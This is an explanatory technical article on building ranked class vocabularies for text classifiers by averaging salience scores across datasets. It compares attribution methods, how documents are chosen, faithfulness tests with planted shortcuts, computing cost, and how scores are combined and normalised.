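# Finding the words a text classifier relies on by averaging salience scores over a dataset

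## What a class vocabulary is and how one is made

A class vocabulary is a ranked list of the words that mattered most to a text classifier when it put texts into one class. A researcher makes one by scoring the words of many texts for their influence on the classifier's decisions, then combining each word's scores across the texts. Developers use such lists mainly to check whether the classifier has learned something it should not have, and an odd word near the top is often the first sign. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, made a list for a classifier that detects spam among Amazon reviews of toys and games, and "Christmas" was among the top ten words for spam.

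### Classifiers, tokens and salience scores

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to text from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of twenty topics for a newsgroup post. It computes a probability for each label and, in the simplest case, predicts the most probable one. Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks trained first on large amounts of general text and then trained further, or "fine-tuned", on labelled examples of the task. BERT is the best-known family of these networks.

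These models are small by current standards, but people still use them because they cost less to run. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were prompted but not fine-tuned. On four standard benchmarks the small classifiers were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Stronger language models have appeared since, so the accuracy results may be out of date, though the cost results probably hold up better.

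A classifier of this kind reads text as units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several subwords. In an example from *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023), BERT's tokenizer splits "patronising" into "patron" and "##ising", where the two hash signs mark a fragment that continues the one before it.

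A salience score, or attribution score, measures how much one token mattered to one prediction. The simplest of the many ways to compute it is to delete a word and see how the prediction changes. *AISA* (2026), which describes a system that assigns standard injury codes to accident reports, removes each word in turn, runs the classifier again and records the drop in the probability of the code. Here is the same calculation for an invented review, "A dull film with good music", which an invented classifier labels "negative" with a probability of 0.80.

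| Token deleted | Probability of "negative" without it | Salience score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.25 | +0.55 |
| film | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| with | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| good | 0.92 | −0.12 |
| music | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Deleting "dull" removes most of the negative label's probability, while deleting "good" raises that probability, so "good" has a negative score. Signed scores like these show whether a token pushed towards the class or away from it. Some methods yield only unsigned scores, which show strength but not direction. With those, "good" would rank second in this review, and a careless reader could mistake it for part of the vocabulary of bad reviews.

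### Why one text is not enough

A table like this cannot support general conclusions. Ebert and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether one sentence contradicts another. In one pair of sentences, the word "not" gets a very high score. The classifier may answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, whatever the context, or it may have handled the negation correctly. The single example fits both explanations, and checking thousands of examples by eye is impractical. Reading a handful is feasible, but they may be unrepresentative, and van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, point out that an explanation of one text does not support valid conclusions about even a quite similar text.

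The best-known illustration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced a salience method called LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that model are the salience scores. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the prediction relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. This might have been peculiar to that post, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

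Ribeiro and colleagues therefore looked for a way to use single explanations to understand the whole model. They set up a matrix with one row per document and one column per word, where each cell held the size of that word's weight in that document. They then gave each word a "global importance", the square root of its column total, so words that helped to explain many documents scored higher. They used these scores to choose a few documents for a person to inspect, and the ranking of words was a by-product.

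Arras, Horn and colleagues published the ranking itself the same year in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016). Their salience method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the classifier's score for a class and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until each word has a positive or negative share of it. For a given class, they ran the method on all 7,532 test posts from twenty newsgroups, regardless of which group each post came from, then sorted the words by relevance and printed the top thirty.

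They did this for two classifiers, a convolutional neural network (80.2% accuracy) and a support vector machine, an older design that works from word counts (80.1%). Despite their similar accuracy, the two worked quite differently. For the newsgroup on space, the network's list began with "spacecraft" and "orbit", while the support vector machine's top twenty included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". "Henry" was there because 79% of its occurrences in the training data were in the space group.

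Arras and colleagues describe sorting words by relevance, without averaging the scores. This let "she" reach twentieth place on the support vector machine's list for medicine, because one post used it 18 times and the high count gave it high relevance. Later work mostly averages, but the idea spread slowly. In *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022), Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues still found little research on combining explanations of single predictions into an explanation of a class. They also noted a much older, related method, in which corpus linguists list "keywords" that characterise a type of text, using the texts alone and no classifier.

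### The procedure in outline

Details vary a good deal from one study to the next, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. Choose the documents, for instance all the texts that the classifier assigned to the class.
2. Run a salience method on each document, and join subwords back into words where the list is to hold whole words. Rönnqvist and colleagues give a split word the highest score among its fragments.
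3. Combine each word's scores across the documents into one number.
4. Filter out punctuation, the model's own marker tokens, and words too rare to judge.
5. Rank what is left and keep the top entries.
6. Test the list, by adding or deleting the listed words and measuring how the predictions move.

A small table can show steps 2 to 5 for the review above and two more invented ones, all of which the invented classifier labels negative. "A" and "with" have already been removed, and a word counts as zero in any review that doesn't contain it.

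| Review | terrible | dull | sequel | avoid | acting | film | music | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull sequel, terrible acting | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrible sequel, avoid | 0.45 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A dull film with good music | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| **Mean of the column** | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

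The bottom row gives the class vocabulary for "negative": terrible, dull, sequel, avoid. The first two are unsurprising, but "sequel" expresses no opinion, so a developer would want to know whether this classifier rates films lower for being sequels. The rank of "sequel" also depends on how the scores are averaged. Dividing each total by the number of times the word occurs, instead of by the number of reviews, puts "avoid" (0.30) above "sequel" (0.18).

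The word "dull" has a score of 0.55 in one review and 0.20 in another. In the first row, "terrible" still supports the prediction when "dull" is removed. Each score applies to one occurrence of a word, so any single number for a word averages over contexts in which the classifier relied on it to different degrees.

Real lists are made in much the same way. Ebert and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments in Wikipedia edit discussions and scored the tokens of every toxic comment in the training data. They kept the five highest-scoring tokens of each comment and scaled each comment's scores to a common length so that no comment could dominate. They then took the mean of each term's column, dropped terms with fewer than 20 occurrences and kept the top ten. These were mostly swear words, along with "stupid" and "idiot". Rönnqvist and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual model,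 to recognise eight kinds of web text, such as narrative, opinion and how-to guides. They used only documents that the classifier had labelled correctly, kept the top 20 words of each, and trained the classifier 100 times to see which words recurred.

The method is still in use, with variations. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) combines word scores over a group of patients for a classifier that flags suspected HIV, and weights them so that a few outlying documents cannot skew the average. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) reports that one list for a whole class was a poor guide to why the detector had flagged a particular utterance, and that separate lists for each type of utterance did better in every setting tested. A class vocabulary describes which words a classifier relies on across many texts, so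 the scores for an individual text are a better guide to how the classifier handled that text.

### Lists that never consult the model

There is a cheaper way to get a list of words typical of a class, and the result can look very similar. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

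Suppose that half of 1,000 reviews are negative and that "sequel" occurs in 40 reviews, 30 of them negative. The word and the class then occur together in 3% of the reviews. If they were independent, they would occur together in 4% times one half, or 2%. The ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is about 0.41, so "sequel" is mildly associated with negative reviews. The calculation uses only the texts and their labels, so the result would be the same even if a classifier gave "sequel" no weight.

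PMI is good at finding oddities in data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, applied it to a collection of sentence pairs in which crowd workers had written, for each given sentence, one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were typical of the contradictions. The workers had evidently found quick ways to contradict a photo caption, many of which described dogs. PMI does have a weakness with rare words, though. When the labels are balanced, as Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, observe, it ranks words purely by how often the label accompanies them and takes no account of how often anyone saw the word. (Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to their raw counts, which damps the effect.)

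The more basic difference is that a model may learn only some of the patterns in its training data, and may respond to things that word counts miss. Film reviews on the site IMDB often end with a rating such as "3 out of 10". The digit "3" occurs in both good and bad reviews, so its PMI is low. But when Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 reviews that BERT had classified as negative and grouped them by their salient tokens, the top tokens in one group were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". PMI is undefined for a word that does not occur in the training data, but Arras and colleagues found some such words at the top of their neural network's lists. This was possible because the network started from ready-made word vectors, which place an unseen word near familiar words of similar meaning.

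On the Wikipedia comments, the PMI and salience lists shared five of their ten words. Only the PMI list included "nipple" and "lick", and only the salience list included "stupid" and "idiot". When Ebert and colleagues inserted the words into harmless comments, the salience list changed the classifier's predictions more. The PMI list's effect was not much smaller, and PMI takes almost no compute, so it makes a sensible baseline. If a class vocabulary merely reproduces the PMI list, the developer learns little about the model that the data did not already show.

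### What it means to rely on a word

People who publish these lists tend to describe them as the words the classifier "relies on". A classifier relies on a word for a class if changing that word, and nothing else, changes its predictions for the class, so this description is a claim about what would happen if the texts were different. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" similarly, by how a model's behaviour changes under an intervention on the data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the matching definition for a single case, which is the output the model would have produced if one thing had been different.

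A word's high place on the list is a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on it, but not proof, partly because the scores themselves may be wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines salience methods that are "complete" (the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline) and "linear" (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). It proves that for model classes as rich as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients, the method Rönnqvist and colleagues used.

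This theorem doesn't apply to scores from deleting words, since each deletion is a small intervention, but these scores can miss words the classifier relies on. If a review contains two words that would each suffice for the negative label, deleting only one changes almost nothing, so both get a score near zero.

Combining the scores is a further source of doubt. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, call such averages "makeshift" because the underlying methods were designed to explain single predictions, not a whole model. Van der Linden and colleagues add that every formula for combining scores relies on assumptions about how single explanations represent the model, and they found that LIME's own global importance did not reliably represent the model.

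The lists are still useful, because they give a developer facing a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens a much better place to start than a random word. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For "sequel", that would mean adding the word to a few thousand positive reviews and counting how many the model then classifies as negative.

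## Choosing the documents and the salience method

Before averaging salience scores, a developer has to choose which texts to score and how to score their words. Both choices change the resulting list of words, and papers often include only a sentence about each.

### Which documents

Suppose the developer wants a list for "negative" from the invented review classifier. The available sets of reviews answer different questions:

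| Documents | Question the list answers |
|---|---|
| All reviews whose correct label is negative | Which words matter when the classifier reads a bad review, whether or not it gets the label right? |
| All reviews the classifier labels negative | Which words lead the classifier to this label? |
| Correct predictions only | Which words support the label when the classifier is right? |
| Good reviews that it labels negative | Which words mislead it into the label? |
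| Bad reviews that it misses | Which words draw it away from the label? |
| Training texts | What did the classifier pick up from its data? |
| Test texts | What does it use on texts it has never seen? |
| Confident predictions only | What do the clearest cases have in common? |

Grouping documents by predicted label fits the usual purpose best, because the developer wants to know what makes the classifier assign the class. Mor and colleagues group documents this way, as did Ebert and colleagues when they looked for patterns in negative film reviews. In *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, an earlier paper on the web-text classifier, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) kept only correct predictions to reduce noise. This suits their partly linguistic aim of describing kinds of web text, because texts in the wrong class would make the description less clear.

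Keeping only correct predictions discards the misclassified texts, which are the most useful ones for finding shortcuts. Suppose the invented classifier labels 480 reviews negative, 440 of them correctly, and "sequel" scores 0.20 wherever it occurs. It occurs in 44 of the correct predictions and 20 of the 40 mistakes. Its document mean is 0.02 over the correct predictions, 0.027 over all 480 reviews and 0.10 over the mistakes. "Sequel" looks like a minor word in the list for correct predictions, but it stands out in the list for mistakes as the likely cause of half the errors.

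Rönnqvist and colleagues note that their method could be used for error analysis by applying it to false predictions. For texts whose correct class the classifier missed, the developer should compute the scores for that class, so that the most negative words are the ones that pulled the prediction away from it. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, tested this on their newsgroup network. They took posts the network had misclassified, scored each word for the correct group with layer-wise relevance propagation, and deleted words from the lowest score upwards. Accuracy on these posts rose as words were deleted, so the negative scores identified words that had caused the errors.

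Comparing the lists of two classes can also help. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) found that a classifier's errors on Banking77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank, tended to fall in classes whose high-scoring LIME words overlapped. If "card" and "payment" top both lists, the classifier may lack a word that tells the two classes apart.

*Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (2017) argues that relevant words are meaningful only if the classifier is fairly accurate. That is right for anyone who wants to learn about the texts. A developer who wants to learn about the model can also study a bad classifier, since it too relies on something, but a class that the model has barely learned may yield mostly noise. In the web-text experiment, the "spoken" class had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.26,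 and no word recurred often enough across training runs to be listed for that class.

A classifier can memorise individual training texts, including words that won't help it classify new ones, so test texts are the safer default for predicting how it will behave in use. Mor and colleagues scored the test set, and Rönnqvist and colleagues scored the third of the documents that they held out of each training run. Training texts are needed to find faults in the training data, and they are usually more plentiful.

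A confidence threshold, such as a probability above 0.9, removes borderline texts, where a weak cue can tip the decision. Those may be the interesting cases. Mor and colleagues came closest to testing a threshold. They processed documents in order from the classifier's most confident prediction to its least, expecting to find the important words early. Other orders gave similar results, which is a reason not to expect much from a threshold. Their length limit may matter more. They used only texts of up to 200 characters, so the resulting list describes how the classifier handles short texts. They chose this limit because each token has less influence in a longer text and the method found fewer important words there.

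### How each method scores a token

All the methods below explain the classifier's output for one class. That output may be the probability or the logit, which is the raw number the classifier converts into a probability.

A neural classifier represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding (768 numbers in the standard BERT model). The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when each of these numbers changes slightly. Gradient L2 is the length of the vector of these rates. If an embedding had only two numbers, with rates of 0.3 and −0.4, the score would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The score is unsigned because a length is never negative. A related method, gradient times input, multiplies each rate by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products, so its score can be positive or negative. If the embedding in the example were (−1, 1), the score would be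 −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7.

A gradient can mislead when the classifier is already certain. Near the top of its range, the output hardly moves whatever happens to a token, so all the gradients shrink towards zero. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline, for instance a text made up of mask tokens, and moving in small steps towards the real text. It computes the gradient at each step and averages the results:

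score = (token's embedding − baseline's embedding) · (average gradient along the path)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products, so the score can be positive or negative. The user has to choose the baseline.

LIME makes its altered copies by hiding random subsets of the words. Each copy becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every word that remains. LIME then fits a linear model to these rows, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard weight as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls. The resulting scores can be positive or negative. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same text can give different scores, and Knab and colleagues count this instability among LIME's main problems.

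Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A word's score is a weighted average of how much the output changes when the word is added to each possible subset of the other words. Unlike deleting one word at a time, this method gives credit to both words when either alone would be enough for the label. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.5 when a text contains neither "dull" nor "terrible", and 0.9 when it contains one or both. Whichever word is added first raises the probability by 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.2 when averaged over the two orders. The scores are signed, so they also show whether a word raises or lowers the output. A text of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, and *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) notes that the exact calculation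 becomes infeasible as the input grows, so practical versions sample the subsets.

Anchors tests whether a word is enough to preserve the prediction. The program keeps the word, masks other words at random and uses a small language model to fill the gaps with plausible replacements. The word's score is the share of these altered texts that keep the original prediction. If the share passes a threshold, such as 0.95, the word is an "anchor" for that text. The score runs from 0 to 1 and has no sign, but a word that is evidence against the class should score low, since keeping it makes the prediction less likely to hold. A more likely error is that common words such as "the" become anchors by chance, because almost any word passes the threshold when almost every altered text keeps its label anyway.

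A transformer (the design behind BERT and today's large language models) computes attention weights as it processes text. Each layer updates a token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens, and the weights set how much comes from each. Users typically read the weights in the last layer, at the position from which the model makes its prediction. These weights are positive and sum to one, so they can't show whether a token counts for or against a label. They also measure only how much information moves from one position to another, and that information may have little effect on the label.

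| Method | Signed? | Work per document |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | No | One run forwards and one backwards |
| Gradient times input | Yes | The same |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | One gradient per step, often 100 steps or more |
| LIME | Yes | Usually 1,000 to 3,000 runs |
| Shapley values | Yes | Doubles with each extra token, unless sampled |
| Anchors | No | Many runs for each token |
| Attention | No | One run |

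### How an opposing word gets onto the list

In the previous section's ranking from three invented reviews, "good" came last for the negative class, with a mean of −0.04. Without the signs, its mean is 0.04, which puts it fifth among the top words for bad reviews, above "acting" at 0.02. The effect would be larger in real data, where bad reviews often include some praise.

Arras, Horn and colleagues show the same thing in a real text, a post from the newsgroup on space that contains the word "ride". When they scored words as evidence for a class other than motorcycles, layer-wise relevance propagation gave "ride" a strongly negative score. The squared gradient, which is unsigned, marked it as mildly relevant to that class. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that is harder for a developer to interpret. They used four methods to score one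 sentence from a film review, with the same BERT classifier each time. "Eastwood" got the highest score from gradient L2, the lowest from LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. The name may have been strong evidence against the label, which would make three of the four results consistent, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

People often take absolute values of signed scores, which creates the same problem. To fix it, the developer can delete each listed word from the texts that contain it and see whether the probability rises or falls. This takes only one extra run of the classifier per occurrence of a listed word.

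### Planted shortcuts

An unsigned method did best in the most informative comparison for BERT, which is a reason not to insist on signed methods. Nobody knows in advance which words a trained classifier relies on, so there is normally nothing to check salience scores against. Bastings and colleagues got round this by adding words to the training data that the classifier would learn to rely on.

"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" adds examples in which invented tokens, found nowhere in the original data, decide the label. In the simplest version, a single token decides it. In the second, the token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, two tokens both occur and their order decides the label. The paper adds these examples to two sets of film reviews (SST2, with about 20 tokens per text, and IMDB, with texts about ten times as long) and to a set of Wikipedia comments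 labelled for toxicity, making each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, it also puts single special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither token is informative alone.

They then trained two kinds of classifier, BERT and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word. On test texts where only the planted rule gave the label, these classifiers scored at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points at most. So the classifiers had learned the rule and were using it, and a faithful method ought to put the planted tokens at the top. The measure is precision: if the shortcut has two tokens, what share of the two highest-scoring tokens are the planted ones? These are the results for the long IMDB reviews, with the better settings for Integrated Gradients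 and LIME:

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

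Gradient L2 is the best choice for BERT. Its precision was typically 0.99 and never fell below 0.87 across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For the LSTM, it usually ranked one token of a pair near the top and the other much lower. On the ordered pairs in IMDB, finding both tokens meant reading about 50 tokens down the LSTM's ranking, compared with two for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are cleaner because each layer adds to the previous layer's output.

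Some minor settings had large effects on precision. For BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking the gradient's length cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel (the earlier rates of 0.3 and −0.4, for example, average to −0.05). Integrated Gradients found the single token in IMDB with a precision of 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens, but 0.59 with a baseline of zeros. Raising its number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little. LIME improved when the number of altered copies rose from 100 to 1,000, but hardly at all from 1,000 to 3,000.

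The results come from one training run per classifier, and a made-up token that determines the label by itself is easier to find than most real shortcuts. The numerical ratings in IMDB reviews are a more natural test. Ebert and colleagues chose gradient L2 because of the planted-shortcut results, and the digit-heavy group they found with it consisted almost entirely of reviews with ratings. But the group contained only half of the 245 such reviews in their sample. In most of the others, at most one digit had a score among the five highest. Either the method missed the rating or the classifier had used other words. Integrated Gradients did poorly on the same task.

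This result is some reason for caution about the web-text lists, which Rönnqvist and colleagues made with Integrated Gradients and XLM-R, a relative of BERT. But it depends so much on the model and the settings that it doesn't show those lists are wrong. A developer who can retrain the classifier can run the same test on it by planting a shortcut in a copy of the training data, training on the copy, and checking which method finds the shortcut.

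### What it costs

The quicker methods score one text in seconds at most, but a class vocabulary may need scores for every token of thousands of texts. When Mor and colleagues ran the published Anchors program on 10,000 documents, it took almost two days. Better code cut this to a little over an hour. They then changed the procedure itself, which made it up to another 30 times faster.

Part of the gain comes from keeping a provisional list. The program updates the top words after each document, so the user can stop as soon as the list looks settled. It also skips words that can no longer make the list. Suppose words are ranked by the share of their occurrences that are anchors, and "avoid" has been an anchor in 2 of 10 occurrences, with 5 left to test. Even if all 5 are anchors, its share will be only 7/15, or about 0.47. If the lowest-ranked word on the provisional list has a share of 0.60,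 the program can stop testing "avoid". Skipping such words was enough on its own to save 30 to 40% of the running time.

The rest comes from accepting rougher scores for single texts, on the reasoning that errors will partly cancel in the average:

- The language model chose each replacement word from 50 candidates instead of 500, which was faster and often gave better lists.
- The program settled for less statistical certainty before declaring a word an anchor, so it needed fewer altered texts. This too usually improved the lists.
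- Words that had often been anchors before faced a lower threshold, which could fall from 0.95 to 0.55. This hurt quality more than any other change.
- The program ignored words with fewer than five occurrences and very common words such as "the".

The fast lists shared around 80% of their words with the slow ones, and deleting the words on either list usually changed the classifier's predictions by about the same amount. But the last time-saving step, skipping common words, can leave out an important word, which the average doesn't show. On one list for genuine toy reviews that included common words, "not" ranked first, and a program that skips common words would miss it.

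Another approach is to train a second network once and then use it to score every input. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) call this network the Explainer. It takes an input and produces a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each token. Multiplying a token's embedding by its value weakens the token without removing it. The training rewards masks that preserve the classifier's answer, make the classifier uncertain when inverted, cover a limited area, and change smoothly from one token to the next. They tested the Explainer on DNA sequences and leave ordinary text to future work. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each level of classification, so their 103,638 test sequences would have taken about a month per level. The Explainer took under 16 hours to train and 20 minutes to process them all.

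The masks separated useful tokens from useless ones. At the broadest level of classification, accuracy was 99% without a mask, 98% with it and 47% with the inverted mask. But the average mask value was 0.73, so most of the input remained, and rounding the values to 0 or 1 cut accuracy to 76%. The preference for smooth masks is also a problem for a class vocabulary, because it gives high values to whole stretches of text, so neutral words would score as high as the important words next to them. Averaging over many texts might remove this effect, except for neutral words that regularly appear near the same important words.

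### Classifiers built on large language models

Many classifiers are now general language models with a prompt such as "Classify the sentiment of this review". These models produce text one token at a time, so there is no fixed set of class probabilities to explain. The usual solution is to use the first token of the answer. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 with a prompt that offered "A" for negative and "B" for positive, and explained the difference between the logits of these two tokens. If the labels are words, several tokens may stand for the same answer, such as "Yes" with and without a leading space. *TabSHAP* (2026), which deals with tabular data, adds up the probabilities of all these variants because scores based on only one were unstable.

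Once the developer has a number to explain, they can use any of the earlier methods. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. The method also scores the instructions in the prompt, so the developer has to discard those scores before combining documents, or "sentiment" and "classify" may end up in the vocabulary.

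Commercial models often run on the provider's computers, where users cannot obtain gradients or attention weights. Deleting or masking tokens still works, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out, if the service reports token probabilities. TokenSHAP doesn't need those probabilities. It omits tokens from the prompt, collects the model's answers and measures how similar their wording is to the original answer. This is a crude measure for a classifier because a one-word answer either changes or stays the same. A word whose removal lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.99 to 0.60 would appear to have no effect. Deletion also requires many queries, such as 200,000 to remove each word in turn from 1,000 reviews of 200 words each.

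Recent tests of faithfulness give mixed results. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in 0.3% of the training reviews, one actor always in positive reviews and another always in negative ones. The classifier labelled 84% of positive test reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54% when the actor from the negative reviews appeared in them. They checked whether salience scores could be used to distinguish the planted name from a random one. LIME and their own method both did this better than Integrated Gradients. Their method finds the parts of the network that contribute directly to a label and traces their output back to the tokens they attend to. It needs a single run, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

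Their method can give a high score to the wrong token, because these models process text from left to right and later tokens accumulate information from earlier ones. In "4/10", the "10" scored higher than the "4". Even when the model has processed a sentence correctly, the full stop might get the highest score. A class vocabulary built from these scores would have the same weakness.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested prompted versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, two openly available models from 2024, on tasks that included film reviews. They first described a flaw in an existing test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its salience score and measures how well the prediction is preserved. The test favors methods that give high scores to everything, because they keep more words. On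 the IMDB film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and beat most of the real methods, which kept about 20.

Huang and Chan therefore made every method keep the same expected share of the words. When the test kept the high-scoring words, most methods then beat random scores on average, but only when more than half of the words remained. No method was best throughout. When the test removed the high-scoring words instead, random scores ranked first for one model and second for the other on the short SST2 reviews. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need more context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. A wrong order would be bad for class vocabularies, which usually keep only the top five or twenty tokens of each text. Averaging removes random errors in the order, but an error that recurs in every text ends up in the vocabulary.

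A method can also do well in such tests and still give an incomplete list of words. *DMDIntel* (2026) masked the highest-scoring tokens in posts from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, and found that accuracy dropped sharply when the scores came from Integrated Gradients. The method achieved this by concentrating on a few toxic keywords, and it overlooked words that mattered because of their context. The resulting list would be accurate, but it would tell a developer little more than that the classifier treats slurs as hateful.

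*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a general explanation for these failures. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, but people want to know the effect of removing a whole word. Methods that remove words produce texts unlike anything in the model's training data, so its output on them may be a poor guide to how it handles normal text. The paper proposes training the model on masked inputs from the start, which doesn't help someone who has to explain a model that is already trained.

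A word that several salience methods rank at the top still needs a deletion test, because methods built on similar calculations can share the same mistakes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) tested whether agreement between methods is a reliable guide, using features inside a language model rather than words. The methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but poorly with the effects that Xie measured by intervening on the features.

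## Combining the scores of many documents into one ranking

After scoring every token in every document, the developer has to combine what may be millions of scores into one score per word. Papers often call this step averaging, but there are at least two ways to do it, and they can produce very different rankings from the same scores.

### One score per word in each document

When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the developer has to combine their scores into one. Suppose "patron" scores 0.10 and "##ising" scores 0.30 in a review. "Patronising" then scores 0.30 if the developer takes the maximum, 0.40 if they take the sum and 0.20 if they take the mean. If "smug" scores 0.35 in the same review, it ranks above "patronising" under the maximum and the mean, but below it under the sum.

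Summing a word's fragment scores makes most sense for methods such as Shapley values, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) uses the sum for this reason when comparing two classifiers that flag biased sentences in news articles. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which searches for shortcuts automatically, also uses the sum, although its scores are attention weights. When scores are unsigned, even an irrelevant token usually scores a little above zero, and this noise adds up across fragments. An irrelevant word in five fragments, each scoring 0.05, would reach 0.25. Tokenizers split rare words most, so the sum pushes rare words up the list.

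Taking the mean avoids this. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses it to pick the words to alter in a robustness test. But a word with one important fragment and several unimportant ones can get a low mean score. Rönnqvist and colleagues use the highest fragment score, which largely avoids both problems but ignores any fragment with a negative score. Ebert and colleagues leave the fragments separate, which loses no information but makes the results harder to read. In one toxic comment, for example, "moron" appears among the top tokens as "mor".

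There are also different ways to count a word that occurs several times in one document. Ebert and colleagues keep the score with the largest absolute value, along with its sign. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* weights each occurrence in a patient's notes by the importance of the passage it comes from, adds them up, and dampens the total by taking its square root, so sixteen equal mentions count four times as much as one. Without any damping, a single document can put a word on the list, as happened with the post that used "she" 18 times. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues apply it to text, doesn't require this choice because it records only whether a word is present, so each distinct word gets one weight per document.

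### Putting documents on the same scale

Scores from different documents are not directly comparable. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the size of LIME's weights depends on the number of words in the explanation and on the probability that the weights have to account for. Gradients shrink when the classifier is nearly certain, so without a correction, the documents it is most certain about may count least. Ghosh found that, for one of the two bias detectors, scores were larger on average in neutral sentences it wrongly flagged than in biased sentences it correctly flagged, so a ranking based on raw scores would give extra weight to the detector's mistakes.

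Ebert and colleagues and Rönnqvist and colleagues both deal with this by scaling each document to unit length:

scaled score = score / √(sum of the squared scores in the document)

A document whose two tokens score 3 and 4 ends up with 0.6 and 0.8, and so does a document whose tokens score 0.03 and 0.04.

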